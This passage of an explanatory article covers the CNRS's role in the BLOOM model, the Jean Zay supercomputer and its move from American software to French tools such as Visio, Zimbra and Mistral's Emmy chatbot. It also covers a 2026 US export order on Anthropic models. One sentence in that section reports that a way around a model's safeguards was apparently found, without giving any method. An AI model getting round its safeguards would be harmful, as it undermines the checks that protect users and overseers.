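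BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It was about the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI had built two years earlier and kept on its own servers. BLOOM could produce text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and the CNRS describes it as the largest open multilingual language model of its time. Anyone could download and use it for free, including for business, under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. When the model came out, Petit welcomed it as an original collaboration between public and private partners, and said that AI research needed their combined skills and equipment.

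BLOOM avoided one of the main objections to the Facebook partnership because none of the partners could keep the results to itself. But France remained dependent on the United States, since the processors and much of the software were American.

BLOOM was also soon outdated. It was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly two for each parameter. A few weeks after its training began, researchers at DeepMind showed that the same amount of computing gives better results with a smaller model and much more text, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's Paris researchers did much of the work on Llama, which applied this finding and used even more text per parameter in its smaller versions. The largest Llama of February 2023 had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was little more than a third of BLOOM's size and clearly better at most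 English tasks. Two of the researchers behind Llama left Meta that spring to found Mistral.

### Open models in France after BLOOM

After BLOOM, an extension in 2024 added 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors to Jean Zay and raised its capacity from about 37 to 125.9 petaflops, or nearly 126 million billion calculations per second. The CNRS counts it among the most powerful machines in Europe. The CNRS also employs 20 engineers to help scientists use AI, seven of whom support users of Jean Zay, and they have given advanced help to 86 projects since 2021.

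The large companies' computing capacity grew faster. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, about 240 times as many as the extension of Jean Zay provided. Climate scientists, physicists and many others also use the French supercomputer, so no single project can occupy it for long.

Public and non-profit groups in France have continued to build open language models, though smaller ones than BLOOM. The software company Linagora and its academic partners trained Lucie, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the Jean Zay supercomputer. They withdrew its public chatbot in January 2025, days after its launch, because it gave absurd answers. Later that year, Inria researchers released Gaperon, a family of French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters. Kyutai, which is privately funded, also publishes its research openly.

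Other teams use Jean Zay to develop specialised systems. Hervé Bredin, a CNRS researcher in Toulouse, used it to train the neural networks of pyannoteAI, a start-up he co-founded that transcribes conversations and recognises who is speaking. A laboratory in Bordeaux is developing a language model to help doctors interpret brain scans. These projects fit Petit's idea of a partnership better than a race to build the largest model would, because each starts from a defined scientific problem and could lead to a product.

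By 2026, France's largest general-purpose models came from Mistral, a private company that publishes some of its models and supplies the CNRS with a chatbot. In its March 2026 booklet, the CNRS still cited BLOOM, then nearly four years old, as its example of a large language model trained on Jean Zay.

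## Dependence on American technology and the CNRS's move to French tools

Petit's known public statements barely touch on American software. In January 2018 he mentioned Facebook as a partner that Inria's quality had attracted, and his 2022 warning about sovereignty was about research spending. In *Et pourtant la confiance*, an article on trust in science for the July 2025 issue of the magazine Octave, Petit (2025) described the danger of political interference in research, including ideological pressure in the United States on fields such as climate science and public health. In the radio remarks that franceinfo reported on 10 June 2026, he again talked about investment.

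The CNRS nevertheless began to replace American software while Petit ran it. As chief executive he was responsible for the policy, but it is unclear how far he shaped it. The public explanations have come from Marie-Pierre Fontanel, the CNRS's information systems director. Some of the pressure came from the state's digital directorate (DINUM), which makes office software for civil servants and wants public bodies to use it.

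### Zoom

The CNRS began reviewing its digital tools in late 2024 and made the first changes in early 2025. The CNRS says it changed tools mainly because scientific and administrative data stored in a cloud outside the European Union might leak, and because the software was expensive.

The CNRS dropped Zoom first, which had cost it €400,000 a year, or about €11 per employee. Staff can now make video calls with DINUM's Visio and send messages with Tchap, which has more than 800,000 registered users across the French civil service, about half of whom use it regularly.

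In *Intelligence artificielle et recherche scientifique*, a draft text for the researchers' union SNCS-FSU, Belorgey, Gauron and colleagues (2026) point out that Visio, the French replacement, can subtitle and summarise meetings automatically. They write that this is convenient but means that somebody could record, check and reuse everything people say in them. The switch moves these conversations from an American company to the French state, which also employs most of the participants.

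### Emmy

On 17 December 2025 the CNRS offered its employees Emmy, a chatbot from Mistral AI. *CNRS Launches a Secure Generative AI Tool with Mistral AI*, a notice from the Marseille laboratory iSm2, gives security as the aim. Fontanel says the reason is that American and Chinese models dominate the market and leave the CNRS with no control over its data.

Emmy is a version of Le Chat, Mistral's general chatbot. Boucaud's notes in *CNRS AI chat* come from a session he organised at a CNRS physics laboratory in February 2026. The CNRS presented Emmy as the only authorised chatbot, which ruled out ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek for work, though staff could also use tools run by French universities. Mistral guaranteed that it would keep uploaded documents confidential and not train its models on them.

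The CNRS says that Emmy has over 1,300 regular users. That is just under 4% of its nearly 35,000 staff. The figure is hard to interpret, since the other 96% may have no use for a chatbot, use Emmy occasionally, or use a forbidden one. But the number of users could affect whether the CNRS keeps Emmy. When someone at the session asked whether it was worth investing time in a tool that might disappear after a year, they were told that the CNRS would probably keep it if adoption was massive.

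Emmy is more awkward to use in the joint research units, because the CNRS pays only for its own employees and tells university staff to ask their universities for such tools. A CNRS physicist can share a library of documents in Emmy with colleagues who have a CNRS address, but not with a university lecturer in the same unit. The number of regular Emmy users is little more than 1% of the number of people who work in the joint units.

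### Email and SharePoint

In April 2026, while Petit was interim president, the CNRS moved its email from Microsoft Exchange to Zimbra, an open-source system. The CNRS had paid an outside firm to host Exchange, but Renater, the French public network for research and education, runs Zimbra for it at no charge. The CNRS expects to save €20 million over six years.

The move went badly at first. Fontanel admits that it was not easy for staff, that the user experience is still worse than it should be, and that her department had not foreseen the technical problems with Outlook, Microsoft's email program. The new platform was also unstable, though she says it no longer is. Regional offices had to work hard to help staff.

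The savings figure doesn't include that labour. If each employee lost two hours to the migration, and an hour of work costs the CNRS €40, the loss would be €2.8 million, or most of the first year's saving. The two hours and the €40 are guesses, but the saving recurs after this one-time loss, so the switch should still pay for itself fairly quickly.

SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents, will be harder to replace. Microsoft has announced that it is moving the product to the cloud, and the government has told public bodies to leave it. The CNRS will start leaving at the end of 2029. It has 2,000 shared workspaces on SharePoint, as well as its intranet and the portal that laboratory directors use. Fontanel says no single tool can do everything SharePoint does, so the CNRS is considering combining its own sDrive with several DINUM programs.

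| Product | Replacement | Start of change | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Visio and Tchap | early 2025 | €0.4 million |
| Microsoft Exchange | Zimbra, run by Renater | April 2026 | about €3.3 million |
| Microsoft SharePoint | several tools, still under study | end of 2029 | €2 million |

Together the three changes would save about €5.7 million a year, or roughly 0.14% of the CNRS's budget. That would pay for about 28 of the starting grants that Petit had wanted for new researchers. *Sauvons le CNRS et la recherche publique*, a petition to the Assemblée nationale that cites the French Academy of sciences, puts the expected deficit for 2026 at €218 million, about 38 times the savings. The figures leave out what Renater and DINUM spend on the replacements, and the CNRS gives no price for Emmy, which is presumably an added cost.

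### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, two days after Macron appointed Petit's successor, the US government issued an export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans, but its other models remained available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

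The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration and said it revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Fontanel said current events showed that the CNRS's dependence on non-European digital tools was "critical". The order gave the CNRS a public example of a risk that had until then seemed rather theoretical. It can't have been a reason for the CNRS's policy, which was by then about 18 months old, and it can't have interrupted much authorised work with chatbots, since the CNRS had already told its staff not to use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

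French politicians took it the same way. In *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, a question to the government, Albertini said that AI was no longer a market but a weapon, and asked which sovereign tools France could count on next time. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, thought the order might backfire because it had forced companies everywhere, including American ones, to do without the model. He expected Washington to adjust it within days.

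The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and that access began to return on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. The interruption had lasted nearly three weeks. It would have had little effect on a laboratory that could switch to another chatbot, but one that had built its data analysis around Fable 5 would have had to stop that work or rebuild it.

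### What the French tools protect against

The Assemblée nationale was already investigating this kind of dependence. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), the inquiry's report, was published on 8 July. It covers foreign access to French data, cost, and the risk that a supplier cuts off a service. The CNRS's changes help more with some of these problems than with others.

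Leaving Exchange probably matters most for controlling who can access data, because a researcher's mailbox holds unpublished results, draft contracts and opinions on job candidates. American companies have to answer requests from US federal authorities, and Chatelain concludes that existing legal and technical safeguards do not remove the risk of disclosure. Moving the servers to France would therefore not be enough if an American company still ran them. Renater is a French public body, so it offers better protection than a Microsoft data centre outside Paris would.

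Chatelain estimates that French public administrations spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European companies and could already replace €1 billion of it. The CNRS's savings are a tiny part of that. Dependence also causes problems beyond price, since a decision by Microsoft about SharePoint has left the CNRS with years of work.

The inquiry's main example of a sudden loss of service is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. After Washington sanctioned him, American digital services automatically suspended his accounts, and he also lost means of payment. His case is more relevant to email and video calls than the Anthropic order, which affected two AI models and no office software. With Visio and Zimbra, the CNRS no longer needs an American company's permission to hold video meetings or send email.

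The CNRS still relies on other American products. Some of its staff read their mail in Outlook, and Renater runs Zimbra, which is developed by an American company, Synacor, although Renater could keep running its current version. Hardware is a bigger problem. ILaaS (2025), a group of French universities that share AI servers, lists the United States, Taiwan and China as the sources of AI infrastructure. The Jean Zay supercomputer runs on American processors.

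Mistral has the same problem. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026) records the testimony Mistral's chief executive gave to the inquiry under oath a month before the American order. Asked whether Europe could compete in AI without depending on suppliers from elsewhere, Mensch answered, "Obviously not." He also said that nobody in Europe could finance the largest data centres, so foreign investors had to. He sees sovereignty as a matter of leverage, and thinks a country must make and export some digital services to have anything to bargain with.

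At another of the inquiry's hearings, a witness noticed that the Assemblée nationale itself was using Zoom. He said this was not a problem in itself, but became one when there was no alternative and the Americans did not have to use European tools in return. By that test, the CNRS is better off with Visio even if Zoom works better, because it could go back to Zoom if Visio failed.

### A weaker chatbot or control of the data

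The case for Emmy is less clear, because the gap in quality is larger. American companies make the most capable models, and Mistral's critics had said for months that Chinese open models had overtaken it too. Mistral responded in October 2026 with Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, according to Lellouche (2026) in *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA*. That is nearly six times as many as BLOOM had, though size alone is a poor measure of quality. Mensch had also told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find all the software flaws that Mythos was said to have found. But he was selling a competing product, and a flaw is easier to find once someone else has announced it.

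A somewhat weaker model may be good enough for summarising a document or correcting a grant application in English, but programming is different. Two months after its launch, Emmy had no coding agent, a tool that writes and tests software by itself, and no API, which lets a researcher's own program send requests to a model. An astrophysicist who wants to process a million images could not do it by typing into a chat window. Boucaud noted that the CNRS was forbidding non-sovereign tools without having an answer to this need, and he promised to press for one.

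Belorgey and colleagues call Emmy undoubted progress over the tools of the GAFAM and OpenAI, and say the ban on other chatbots is understandable in that light. But they object to the lack of consultation. In March 2026 the CNRS's health and safety committee complained that management had introduced Emmy without consulting it, and reminded the CNRS of its duty to study the effects on working conditions.

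They also doubt that the CNRS controls its data as well as it claims. As of May 2026, Emmy seemed to run on Mistral's servers, and the union did not know whether Mistral anonymised the data, reported any of it to the employer or trained models on it. Mistral's guarantee to the CNRS covers training, if it can be trusted, but not what the employer can see. The union suspected that Mistral trained its models on servers under American law, whereas Mensch testified that the company was training its new generation of models in France. Belorgey and colleagues advise researchers to run models on their own computers where they can.

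That advice points to a weakness in Fontanel's argument. A Chinese chatbot on a Chinese server takes the user's data out of French control, but when a laboratory downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machine, the data stay in the laboratory. The model's country of origin then matters much less for confidentiality, though it still matters for the model's biases and perhaps for its security.

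Other French research bodies decide which AI tools staff may use by how sensitive the data is. The atomic energy commission, the CEA (2026), says in a draft charter that staff may enter only public information into online chatbots, including Mistral's Le Chat as well as ChatGPT and Claude. All other information must stay on internal services such as Maïa, a platform for the CEA's 22,000 employees that uses Mistral's models. The CEA (2026) renewed its agreement with Mistral in June. The agricultural research institute, INRAE (2026), also tells staff never to put non-public data into certain AI services. An INRAE guide from November 2025 lists ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as tools for writing code, along with French and Chinese models that scientists can install on the institute's own machines.

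Such a rule lets a researcher use the best model on published data while protecting the rest. It also requires thousands of people to judge correctly, every day, whether a file is sensitive, and some of them will get it wrong. The CNRS's rule is easier to follow and enforce. The French government has since taken a similar approach. From 16 June 2026, it extended French AI tools to all state employees and barred them from using ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026).

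A blanket ban is easier to defend when the approved tool covers what people need, but Emmy still had no API in May 2026, according to the union. Mistral makes coding agents, so the CNRS could give its programmers one without going back to an American supplier, though it would have to buy a larger contract.
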